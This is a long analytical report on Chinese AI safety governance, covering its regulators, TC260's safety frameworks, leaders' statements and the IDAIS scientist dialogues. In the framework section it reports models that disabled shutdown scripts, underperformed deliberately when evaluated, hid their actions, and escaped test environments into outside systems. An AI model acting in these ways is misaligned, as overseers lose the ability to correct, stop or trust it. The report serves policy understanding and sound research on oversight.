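# Can outsiders influence how China governs AI safety?

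## What would it mean to influence Chinese AI safety policy from outside?

Outside influence on Chinese AI safety policy means attempts by people and organisations abroad to change how the Chinese government and Chinese companies handle catastrophic AI risk. This is the risk of mass harm from misuse, such as a biological or cyber attack using AI, or from loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Most of the attempts concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Chinese developers have worked at or near that frontier since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. A disaster involving one of their models could also harm people outside China.

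Tractability and the counterfactual are two useful ideas for judging such attempts. Tractability is how much progress on a problem a given amount of extra money or effort would probably produce. Even an enormous problem has low tractability if another million dollars would change nothing. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the effort. In May 2024 the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI signed a set of safety commitments at an international summit in Seoul, the first Chinese company to do so, according to Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*. A foreign organiser who wants credit for that signature has to show that Zhipu then adopted safeguards and that it would not have adopted them anyway.

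There are several kinds of outsiders. Philanthropic funders, such as Coefficient Giving, pay for research and training. Research institutes, such as the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Washington and the Centre for the Governance of AI, study Chinese policy and advise Western governments on it. Scientists, including AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, write papers and sign warnings with Chinese colleagues. Advocates, such as the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, gather signatures for public statements and press for action.

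They also work through different channels. Senior scientists meet and issue joint statements, notably through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Track II dialogues bring together experts and former officials who do not formally represent their governments. Translators put Chinese policy documents into English and Western writing on AI risk into Chinese. Other outsiders support or work with safety organisations inside China, which include Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise.

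### Who decides in China

Outsiders have no formal place in the Chinese system, so they can influence policy only through people who do. A 2023 paper by Matt Sheehan for the Carnegie Endowment describes Chinese AI policy as passing through a four-layer funnel. First, real-world events create a problem, as the release of ChatGPT did in late 2022. Xi Jinping's views and Communist Party ideology then define the problem and rule out some answers. Scholars, think tanks, journalists and companies debate solutions in a "world of ideas", and Party and state agencies turn some of those solutions into rules. The order is loose, and proposals often return to an earlier layer.

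Nobody will adopt a policy that contradicts Xi's expressed wishes, but as of 2023 Sheehan had found no sign that Xi was managing AI rules in detail. In a 2018 speech, Xi called for AI that is safe (or secure), reliable and controllable, and left others to define those terms.

A newer map of those others comes from Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, written after Xi and President Trump met in May 2026 and agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. With some details from Elmgren and Guest (2024), in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese institutions that resemble Western AI safety institutes, the main actors are these:

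| Actor | What it is | Part in AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo and Party commissions | The Party leadership | Set direction and approve major steps, but seldom work on technical requirements |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Internet and data regulator | Writes and enforces most binding AI rules; reviews generative AI products before public release |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Economic planning ministry | Coordinates AI policy across ministries; leads the plan to spread AI through the economy |
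| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Science ministry | Advises the leadership on where the science is heading; funds large projects |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Industry ministry | Oversees industrial uses of AI; co-signs CAC rules and supplies technical work for them |
| TC260 | National standards committee for cybersecurity, under the CAC | Writes technical standards and a framework of AI risks |
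| CAICT | Think tank under MIIT | Tests models and advises on policy |
| Developers, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu | Companies | Register their services, assess their own models and build the safeguards |

The CAC matters most for anyone who hopes China would keep a dangerous model off the market. Elmgren and Guest judge that if China ever blocked a release on safety grounds, the CAC would probably make the decision. It also has close access to the top leadership, since it serves as the office of a Party commission chaired by Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff. But its work has been controlling online content, and it has little experience of discussing technical regulation with foreign officials.

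The CAC does not decide alone. After ChatGPT exposed a gap with the United States, the leadership apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy, and since mid-2023 the NDRC has signed important regulations directly after the CAC. The NDRC's role was never made public, so outsiders don't know exactly how the coordination works. In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT jointly issued opinions on AI agents, which Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes as pursuing faster development and stronger security at once. These agencies compete with each other, and an outsider who persuades one still has to deal with the others.

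Companies have had more freedom over frontier safety than over political content. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, write that many developers had fairly wide latitude to set their own frontier safety policies. They add that DeepSeek's success drew the Party's attention, and that firms may now hesitate to depart from what they think the leadership wants.

### Why outsiders go to professors

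Technology executives are the loudest voices in the American debate over AI policy. Sheehan observed in 2024 that Chinese business leaders are less eager and less able to shape public argument, while academics fill the government's advisory bodies and help develop policy. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls academics "main conduits for policy ideas". University presidents are generally Party officials, and some professors advise senior leaders directly. Tsinghua University in Beijing stands out because it combines these political connections with a long history of partnerships abroad.

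Singer and colleagues describe several of these academics as policy entrepreneurs, meaning well-connected experts who try to get government to adopt an idea. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and Turing Award winner, has received a public letter of praise from Xi and has repeatedly warned that AI could destroy humanity. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, runs a Tsinghua centre that holds security talks with American think tanks. Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, chaired a science ministry expert committee that published ethical norms in 2021, including one that AI should always remain under human control. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative contained almost the same phrase two years later. Sheehan thinks the committee's principles influenced the later document. That is plausible, but the wording doesn't show how much the leadership worried about losing control of AI.

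There is better evidence that scholars can change a rule. In April 2023 the CAC published a draft regulation on generative AI that would have required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, which no developer of a large language model could do. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published proposed amendments, while companies, especially Baidu, lobbied quietly for similar changes. The final version, published in July, reflected many of these suggestions. But the scholars obtained a looser rule at a time when the leadership wanted growth, which doesn't mean they could as easily obtain a stricter one.

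The channel may also have narrowed. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes a government that has grown much more cautious about AI rules and says academic debates seem to have limited influence on policymaking. Sheehan sees a lasting problem for foreigners, because the Chinese people best placed to talk to them often have little real power, and more powerful people often lack the experience or inclination to do so.

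### Five levels of change

If outside influence works, something in China should change, and the changes differ greatly in weight. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI (the speaker in Ng, in *AI Policy in China*, a talk from 2024) sorts Chinese AI policy into layers that run from binding regulations to voluntary standards. With weaker steps below those layers and a stronger one above them, there are five levels, here from weak to strong:

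1. A public statement. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that AI undergoing an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival; as jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, points out, the article does not call for slowing down.
2. A new body. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing institutions, appeared in February 2025 to represent China in talks with foreign safety institutes.
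3. A voluntary standard. In September 2024 TC260 published an AI Safety Governance Framework that covers loss of control and help with chemical or biological weapons, among many other risks.
4. A binding rule. The generative AI regulation of 2023 obliges providers of many public services to file with the CAC and assess their own safety.
5. Altered developer practice. After a 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms, Chinese platforms added a switch with which users can turn personalised recommendations off.

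A company's promise ranks at the bottom of this scale, with other public statements, until engineers change their work because of it. A law doesn't guarantee the top level either. The 2022 regulation that produced the off-switch also required platforms to "actively transmit positive energy", a provision that Singer and Sheehan cite as too vague to enforce.

A policy document can lose its references to catastrophic risk as it gains authority. In February 2024, TC260 issued a technical document on testing generative AI that encouraged developers to pay attention to long-term risks such as deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons, but didn't specify any tests for them. The committee then began turning the document into a national standard, which carries more authority, and the first draft, in May, left the long-term risks out.

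The line between voluntary and binding standards is less firm than the list suggests. Developers' legally required self-assessments largely followed TC260's technical document, although nobody formally had to adopt it. Ng finds this hopeful because if regulators came to fear that AI could help someone make a biological weapon, they could add a test for it to the self-assessment without a new law. The difficulty would then be persuading the regulators.

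### One word for safety and security

Anyone looking for such changes in Chinese documents will come across the word *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) notes that the word is part of the Chinese terms for national security and cybersecurity, and is politically loaded because the balance between security and development is one of Xi's core messages. Readers have to work out from context which meaning applies in an official text.

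Chinese policy on *anquan* often concerns censorship, but sometimes it concerns cybersecurity, ordinary product reliability or catastrophic risk. The early CAC regulations on algorithms required *anquan* evaluations largely to stop politically sensitive content. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that a state-led *anquan* benchmark announced in July 2026 covers data leaks and hallucinations, the false statements that models produce.

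A single test may mix all of these. FlagEval, an evaluation platform from the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has a "safety and values" category. Elmgren and Guest found that it checks whether a model "maliciously slanders the CCP" and whether it generates material useful in a cyberattack. A high score could reflect effective censorship, good security or both.

Context only partly clarifies what the Party means by AI *anquan*. A major Party decision of July 2024 called for a system to supervise it. Sheehan concluded that the Party meant large-scale threats to the public, not censorship, because the clause appears in a passage on public security, near food and drug safety, biosecurity and disaster relief, while AI-generated content is covered in a separate section. But the official explainer discussed jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, and did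 not explicitly mention the frontier risks that Western scientists worry about, so even a careful reader could not tell which dangers the new system was meant to address.

### The case for trying, and its limits

The best-known general argument for working on this problem is in *China-related AI safety and governance*, by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives advice on careers with social impact. It starts from the premise that safety from catastrophic AI is a global public good. A country or company that slows down to make its systems safer bears the whole burden, while everyone shares the benefit. Each therefore tends to do too little, and a race for the lead makes this worse. Coordination between China and the United States would help, but because of their rivalry and ideological differences, it will not happen without deliberate effort. 80,000 Hours takes the growing interest in AI safety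 among Chinese scientists and officials as a sign that the problem is "somewhat tractable", but is highly uncertain about how tractable it is overall.

The other half of the argument is that hardly anyone works on the problem. 80,000 Hours guesses that fewer than 1,000 people work full-time on AI governance worldwide and that fewer than a tenth of them, or fewer than 100 people, try to improve coordination between China and the West. The estimate draws on an October 2021 count at two organisations, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Partnership on AI, where three of 60 staff worked on China-related topics. That 5% share would give about 50 people worldwide if the two organisations were typical, but there is no particular reason to think they were. The estimate is good evidence that few people worked on the problem in 2021, but the field has grown since, so it is a poor guide to how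 many do now.

A small field makes each additional worker more valuable only if the work can succeed, and 80,000 Hours is cautious about whether it can. To have a large effect, it says, a person must be in a position to influence key decisions when they matter, and have enough judgement and expertise to push them in a good direction. Advanced AI must also turn out to carry major dangers or benefits, and the coordination problem must be one that can be solved but wouldn't be solved anyway.

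All four conditions must hold together. If each independently had a 50% chance, all four would hold one time in sixteen. Those odds are only illustrative, but they show why 80,000 Hours expects the median person in this field to have little impact. It still recommends the work to people who suit it, because the rare success could be very large and expertise on China is useful elsewhere. It also warns that people can do harm, for instance by joining a Chinese AI company to make it safer and ending up mainly speeding up its model development.

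The argument relies heavily on coordination between governments, but Sheehan thinks the most important steps on AI safety, for now, will be ones that China and the United States each take at home. He also thinks a promise by one is unlikely to make the other act. Contact could still matter by spreading news of emerging dangers and methods for testing models. On that view, an outsider could do some good in China without an agreement between the governments, provided that a Chinese regulator or developer found the methods worth using.

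## What does the Chinese government now say and require on catastrophic AI risk?

By late 2026, Chinese officials were speaking about catastrophic AI risk far more openly than they had five years earlier. Xi Jinping had warned in public about losing control of AI, and TC260, the national standards committee, had written about models that refuse to shut down. China's binding AI rules have changed much less and still deal mainly with content. Nearly all the language about catastrophe comes from speeches and voluntary documents.

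### From ethical norms to Xi's speech

A Carnegie Endowment history calls 2017 to early 2020 the "Go-Go Era" of Chinese AI policy, a time of heavy state investment and minimal regulation. The ethical norms of 2021, written by an expert committee, were voluntary. Under their clause on human control, people should be able to stop using an AI system, or suspend it, at any time. The committee did not say how to test for this.

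The 2023 generative AI regulation is binding, but it is not about catastrophic risk. It requires providers to file with the CAC, assess their own safety and uphold "core socialist values", and it bans them from generating content that incites people to overthrow the state. Sheehan and Singer (2025) say in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that China's binding AI rules are driven mainly by the aim of controlling politically sensitive content, and less by concerns about privacy, discrimination and jobs.

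In July 2024 the Party's Third Plenum, a meeting of its Central Committee, ordered a system for supervising AI *anquan* but did not make clear which dangers it meant. Senior leaders then began to speak more directly. At Davos in January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, one of the Party's seven top leaders, described unchecked competition in AI as a "gray rhino", a probable threat that people neglect. He compared safety to a car's brakes, without which nobody can confidently accelerate on a highway. According to AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, he also promised that China would not engage in "reckless international competition".

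At a Politburo study session on AI that April, Xi called for laws, early warning and emergency response to keep the technology safe, reliable and controllable, though he spoke mostly about self-reliance and practical uses. Three months later, Zheng Nanning, the expert who had briefed the leaders, warned that AI capable of improving itself could escape human control, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* on that year's World AI Conference. Outsiders see only summaries of Politburo sessions, so they can't tell whether Zheng raised this danger at the session.

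In October 2025 the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law to include a clause on AI. The newsletter AI Safety in China judged the clause mainly a policy signal, since it gives developers no new duties and doesn't directly address specific risks, such as the use of AI in cyberattacks. The newsletter sees the amendment as part of a strategy of adding AI provisions to existing laws instead of passing a general AI law.

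Xi gave his most important public speech on the subject in July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, collected the main passages in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Xi told the audience that "we must […] constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says this was his first known mention of loss of control in connection with AI specifically. In January he had applied the idea to future technologies in general. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noted that Xi gave safety a prominent place, whereas leaders used to leave it to the end of their remarks.

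Arcesati finds it unclear whether Chinese leaders share the international safety community's concern about alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match what people want. One reason is that "controllable" in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xi did distinguish "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones, which may be a sign that he worries about flaws in the models themselves. But an essay published in the Party's theory journal a day before the speech treated human control more broadly, as the preservation of human judgement and power in an age of AI.

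In November 2026, the same journal, *Qiushi*, warned more explicitly about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations. Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in an outlet this authoritative, according to jacquesthibs, who adds that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

### Three versions of TC260's framework

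TC260 has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The committee's contributors for version 2.0 included leading laboratories and universities, as well as companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official announcement of version 3.0, lists a similar mix of specialist bodies, research institutes and businesses. The framework is therefore a fair guide to what Chinese regulators and technical experts can agree on.

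All three versions include loss of control. In version 1.0, TC260 said that nobody could rule out a future AI that would obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. Version 2.0 added a possible trigger, a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). TC260 also proposed that humans keep the final decision at critical stages and that systems have circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. According to an expert commentary on the CAC's website, the purpose was to guard against threats to human survival.

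TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) added incidents that had already happened. It cites industry reports of models that refused an order to shut down and altered or disabled the shutdown script. In other reports, models detected that they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Some broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. The framework doesn't name any companies, but the last example closely matches a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

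In the preface of version 3.0, TC260 adds a longer-term worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up their own development. It writes that AI already shows signs of this, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. It calls for research on shared guidelines for dealing with catastrophic AI risk. It also repeats, almost word for word, the measures Xi listed in a speech two months earlier: laws and regulations, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

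Version 3.0 gives agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, their own risk category and a nine-page appendix. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained the change in an interview with the state broadcaster CCTV, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), saying that earlier models answered questions, whereas an agent's actions on a network can have physical effects.

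TC260 had already written in version 1.0 that AI could help people without expertise make biological and chemical weapons. In version 2.0 it added that terrorists might obtain the knowledge from models that look up outside documents while they answer, so developers should keep sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of their training data. Sheehan and Singer consider this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training a modern model inevitably gives it some knowledge with both peaceful and military uses.

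Other official statements on these weapons have been patchy. The government's arms control white paper of late 2025 flagged the risk of combining AI with dual-use chemicals, but AI Safety in China points out that it omitted other ways AI could help someone build weapons of mass destruction or attack computer networks. In early September 2026, shortly before TC260 published version 3.0, the CAC flagged risks from loss of control and from AI combined with biology, AI Safety in China reported. So far the CAC has only named these risks, and developers can comply with the 2023 regulation without measuring them.

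Cyber misuse has grown from one item among many into a major theme. Version 1.0 mentioned AI-designed cyber weapons. In version 2.0, TC260 warned that open models would make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". Version 3.0 has a separate category for AI's effects on cybersecurity, with three dangers: attackers who can direct a complex operation in ordinary language, defences that no longer keep up, and agents that start an attack by themselves while pursuing a legitimate task.

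China's security services share this concern. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. Gulf News reports in *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) that the hacking ability of the top models is changing how Beijing sees the dangers. Of all the catastrophic risks, cyberattack fits most easily into the Party's existing idea of security, because the attacker could be a foreign state.

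### What developers have to do

The framework is non-binding guidance, but Wen describes it as a yardstick regulators can use to assess companies. The CAC has not rushed to issue new binding rules since 2023, and Geopolitechs argues that the agency instead keeps its influence by updating the framework each year.

Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to the voluntary one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but expect China to turn its own into binding standards and rules much faster. They have one good example in the standards on labelling AI-generated content. In January 2025, only four months after version 1.0, TC260 drafted a list of the standards needed to carry out the framework, and some of the labelling standards were in force by October.

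That example concerns content, but standards on catastrophic risk have come more slowly. China's first national standards on AI security, which TC260 completed in 2025, covered only current harms, as AI Safety in China noted. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) is harsher, arguing that standards the CAC released in March 2025 put the Party's control of information into practice under the name of AI safety. In September 2025, TC260 issued a guide to handling AI emergencies that grades incidents by severity but does not explicitly address frontier risks.

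TC260 created a working group on AI safety in March 2026. Its chair, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at the group's first meeting. A few days later, TC260 published its priorities for the year. According to AI Safety in China, they include grading AI applications by risk, safety guardrails, agents, chatbots that imitate people, and data protection. Loss of control and biological weapons are not separate items, though work on agents and guardrails could partly cover them.

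Regulators have gone furthest on agents. In May 2026, the CAC and two other agencies issued guidelines that name "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Under the guidelines, developers should improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines apply equally to an agent that deletes a company's files and one that tries to escape supervision. A 90-page TC260 report on agents has a similar emphasis. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes it as mostly about near-term problems such as data leaks, with some measures for limiting an agent's autonomy and intervening in its work.

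A general AI law could go further. Two groups of Chinese legal scholars have been drafting proposals for years, and in early 2026 both gave more attention to extreme risks. The proposal from the group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would require developers to monitor and assess their models, and to take technical measures against catastrophes that loss of control might cause. In August a senior foreign ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating its research on AI legislation. Research is an early stage, and the government has not said whether or when it will propose a law.

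On the scale of five levels, the main items stand as follows:

| Date | Item | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Ethical norms | 3, voluntary standard | Set a principle of human control, with no test |
| 2023 | Generative AI regulation | 4, binding rule | Imposes real duties, mainly on content |
| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision | 1, statement | Orders a supervision system but leaves its purpose unclear |
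| 2024–2026 | TC260 frameworks 1.0 to 3.0 | 3, voluntary standard | Cover catastrophic risks in growing detail |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session | 1, statement | Calls for early warning and emergency response |
| October 2025 | Cybersecurity Law amendment | 4 in form, 1 in effect | Puts AI into a law without new duties for developers |
| March 2026 | TC260 working group | 2, new body | Has a mandate to plan AI safety standards |
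| May 2026 | Guidelines on agents | 3, close to 4 | Come from regulators and address developers directly |
| July 2026 | Xi's conference speech | 1, statement | Gives loss of control the highest political backing so far |
| September 2026 | CAC warnings on loss of control and biology | 1, statement | Name the risks |

Of these items, only the 2023 regulation imposes binding duties on developers, and it covers catastrophic risk least. In July 2026 Lu still described China's requirements for foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products run on, as modest. Evidence of the fifth level, altered practice, has to come from the developers themselves.

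### Other priorities

Some official bodies have considered catastrophic risk and decided it can wait. In late 2025, CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, published a long safety report accepting that very advanced AI could escape control. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT ranked this as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it thought it unlikely in the near term. The ranking is strong evidence of official thinking at that time, since CAICT advises the ministry and tests models. It is weaker evidence of official thinking in late 2026, because by then TC260 had written about real models evading shutdown.

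CAICT has not consistently tested for catastrophic risks. Its first safety benchmark, in April 2024, included "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". A year later its quarterly update reported only on hallucinations, as Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist, observed in the newsletter ChinAI. In February 2026 CAICT released a second version of the benchmark with a new category for frontier safety, which covers deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. But the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the benchmark, and according to the newsletter AI Safety in China, it was unclear when CAICT would test the rest.

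The government puts growth first even in documents about safety. In framework 3.0, TC260 calls innovation and development the first priority in the same sentence that mentions catastrophic risk. The government's "AI+" plan aims to raise adoption of new AI devices and agents among people and businesses above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Officials who have to meet such targets have little reason to welcome a requirement that delays a product.

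Channing Lee (2026) explains these priorities in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, an essay for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. Lee argues that the American debate is about safety versus speed, whereas the main tension in China is between control and speed. Control means the Party's command over information, data and social order, and speed means rapid adoption as well as better models. Lee's best evidence is the September essay by Chen Yixin, who listed six kinds of AI risk, beginning with political security, which includes fake videos of leaders that might set off unrest. Chen's proposed response to these risks was stronger Party leadership, better monitoring and more domestic technology, and he did not suggest slower development.

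Lee places the CAC and the Ministry of State Security on the side of control, and the economic planning and industry ministries on the side of speed. The people who work on frontier risk, in the science ministry, universities and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, appear to have much less authority than either group. This division fits the binding rules well but TC260's latest framework less well, because a model that disables its own shutdown script is a technical danger whatever its effect on the Party. Lee accepts that the division is imperfect and that Chinese policy addresses loss of control. The Party may also care about loss of control because it could not control a system that had escaped human control.

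Confidence in the state's power may make catastrophic AI risk seem less urgent to Beijing. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes how Beijing might deal with a rogue AI: cut the power, black out the internet and detain whoever was responsible. These measures might work for a system in a Chinese data centre, but not for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because copies would be running on computers abroad.

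China still supports open-weight models, and Xi repeated the commitment in his July speech. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, sees a rare opportunity for China to make other countries dependent on its technology while cheap American alternatives are lacking. Chinese developers also argue that security teams can inspect and adapt open models for defence. TC260 notes in framework 3.0 that outsiders cannot easily audit the safeguards of a closed model, but that users can strip the safeguards from an open one and its developer cannot repair every copy. Schaefer expects more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish. When China introduced export controls on AI in October 2026, AI Safety in China wrote that they were "not the end of open weight".

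Beijing's refusal to slow down was clearest in September 2026. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" (a coordinated limit on how fast the most capable models advance) and said it would need China's cooperation. China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". In The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies because it regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability".

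This was a rejection of a particular proposal from a competitor, and in the same month TC260 published its most detailed account of loss of control. The American government didn't want a slowdown either. Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown*, found that neither leader was interested in one before their September meeting, and Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". China may still delay some models for its own reasons. Schaefer, in *Trivium China Weekly Recap*, describes a government willing to slow model releases and tighten regulation because it expects the contest over AI to last a decade.

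## Do dialogues between scientists change Chinese positions?

Since 2023, senior Chinese and Western scientists have met regularly to agree on the dangers of advanced AI and what governments should do about them. They have published five joint statements through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) alone, and have presented some of these to Chinese officials. Similar ideas have appeared in Chinese policy, but in many cases Chinese officials were using them before the scientists' statement came out, and there is no public record of a statement changing a government position.

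### From a private meeting to a policy

In theory, a dialogue between scientists works in four steps. Organisers first choose scientists who are respected in their own countries, because a Turing Award winner whom Xi has praised can get a hearing that a foreign campaigner can't. This step can fail if the famous scientists have no say over AI policy, or if all the participants already agreed with each other.

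The scientists then meet in private for two or three days. Without journalists present, nobody has to defend a national position, and people can admit doubts or change their minds. But a participant who must report to superiors afterwards may still repeat official policy.

Next the scientists agree on a text. By drafting it, they learn whether they mean the same thing by a word such as "control", which is useful in itself. But since each person can refuse to sign, the group may settle for phrases vague enough to suit everyone. It may also make demands too ambitious for any government to consider, since professors lose nothing by making them.

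Finally, participants take the text to officials. Outsiders see this step least, although the dialogue's influence on policy depends on it. An official may listen politely and do nothing, or adopt the text's vocabulary but not the policies it recommends. Even an official who agrees may work for a ministry with little power over AI.

### The five IDAIS meetings

Four scientists convened the first dialogue: Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua. Yao and Zhang work in China, so IDAIS is only partly an outside effort. The Safe AI Forum, a small Western nonprofit, organises the meetings. According to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, the forum began as a project of FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, and became independent in late 2024.

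The forum takes no money from AI companies. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two grants for IDAIS, $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. Coefficient Giving has also helped pay the forum's operating expenses, according to Longterm Wiki's *Safe AI Forum — Operating Expenses*. These sums are small compared with the cost of training one frontier model, so even a modest effect on Chinese policy could make them good value.

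The first meeting took place near Oxford in October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. The published list has 19 signatories, four from Chinese institutions. They wrote that AI might pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades (IDAIS, 2023). They asked governments to register all models above some level of capability, including open-source copies, and to require independent audits. They asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also wanted "red lines", limits that would force the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed them, but did not say what the limits should be.

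They filled that gap in Beijing in March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would forbid an AI system to do any of the following:

- copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help;
- unduly increase its own power and influence;
- give substantial help to people designing weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks by itself that do serious financial or comparable harm;
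- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

Developers would have to prove that their systems would not cross these lines. Countries would adopt common requirements, and international auditors would decide whether a country's rules were good enough for its companies to sell abroad.

The group also gained standing in China at the Beijing meeting. Of the 24 people on the list that IDAIS published, 13 came from Chinese institutions or companies, among them Fu Ying, Xue Lan, Zhipu's chief executive Zhang Peng and ByteDance's head of research Li Hang. The scientists spent the second day with senior officials and chief executives. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. The account does not name the officials or mention any promises they made.

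The third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, dealt with how governments could enforce such limits. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed agreements between states on emergencies, including incident reports and contingency plans. It also proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model might be close to a red line. Developers whose models exceeded a threshold would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince scientists the design is safe. The signatories wanted research on verification as well, so that one state could check another's claims without seeing its secrets. They included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland; Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist; and two researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

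By the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, the signatories no longer considered the danger hypothetical, writing that some existing AI systems had shown both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They asked for mandatory safety tests, red lines that other countries could verify, and research into systems that are safe by design. The 32 listed signatories included 15 from China, two of them from CAICT.

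Shanghai also offered the best access to senior officials so far. Shortly before the World AI Conference that month, Geoffrey Hinton and Yao met Chen Jining, the city's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo. Hinton later met a vice minister of science and technology and told him that AI must remain under human control. AI Safety in China says Hinton probably raised frontier risks in both meetings, but the official summaries don't specify which dangers they discussed.

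The latest meeting, in London in April 2026, turned to the threat of AI-enabled attacks by criminals and terrorists. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the statement in both languages. The signatories predicted that groups with very limited means would acquire some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, and said the United States and China had particular responsibility for coordinating a response. Their proposals included a legal agreement to test powerful models before release and delay them where necessary, with special attention to open-weight models because nobody can recall them. They also asked developers of open-weight models to remove the most dangerous biological knowledge from training data, and governments to require DNA and RNA synthesis companies to screen their orders.

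Loss of control, the main subject in Shanghai nine months earlier, appears in the London text only as a future danger. The change may have been tactical as well as a response to events. Beijing and Washington both fear hackers and terrorists, and neither has to accept a theory about AI goals to act against them.

### Looking for the statements in Chinese policy

If a Chinese document repeats an idea from IDAIS, the first thing to check is whether Chinese officials had already expressed it. They were concerned about losing control of AI before the dialogues began. In July 2023, three months before the Oxford meeting, Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, compared unregulated AI to a runaway horse. In remarks collected by MIRI, he asked for risk warning and response mechanisms and said countries must "ensure that risks beyond human control do not occur". China's national ethical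 norms had required human control two years earlier.

| IDAIS proposal | Closest Chinese policy | Likely influence |
|---|---|---|
| Register powerful models (2023) | The 2023 regulation made many public AI services file with the CAC | None visible: the rule came first and doesn't depend on a model's power |
| Spend a third of research budgets on safety (2023, 2024) | A 2025 action plan asks for more safety research | Weak: the plan sets no figure |
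| Forbid self-replication, deception and help with weapons of mass destruction (March 2024) | A TC260 document named all three dangers in February 2024 | None visible: TC260 published first |
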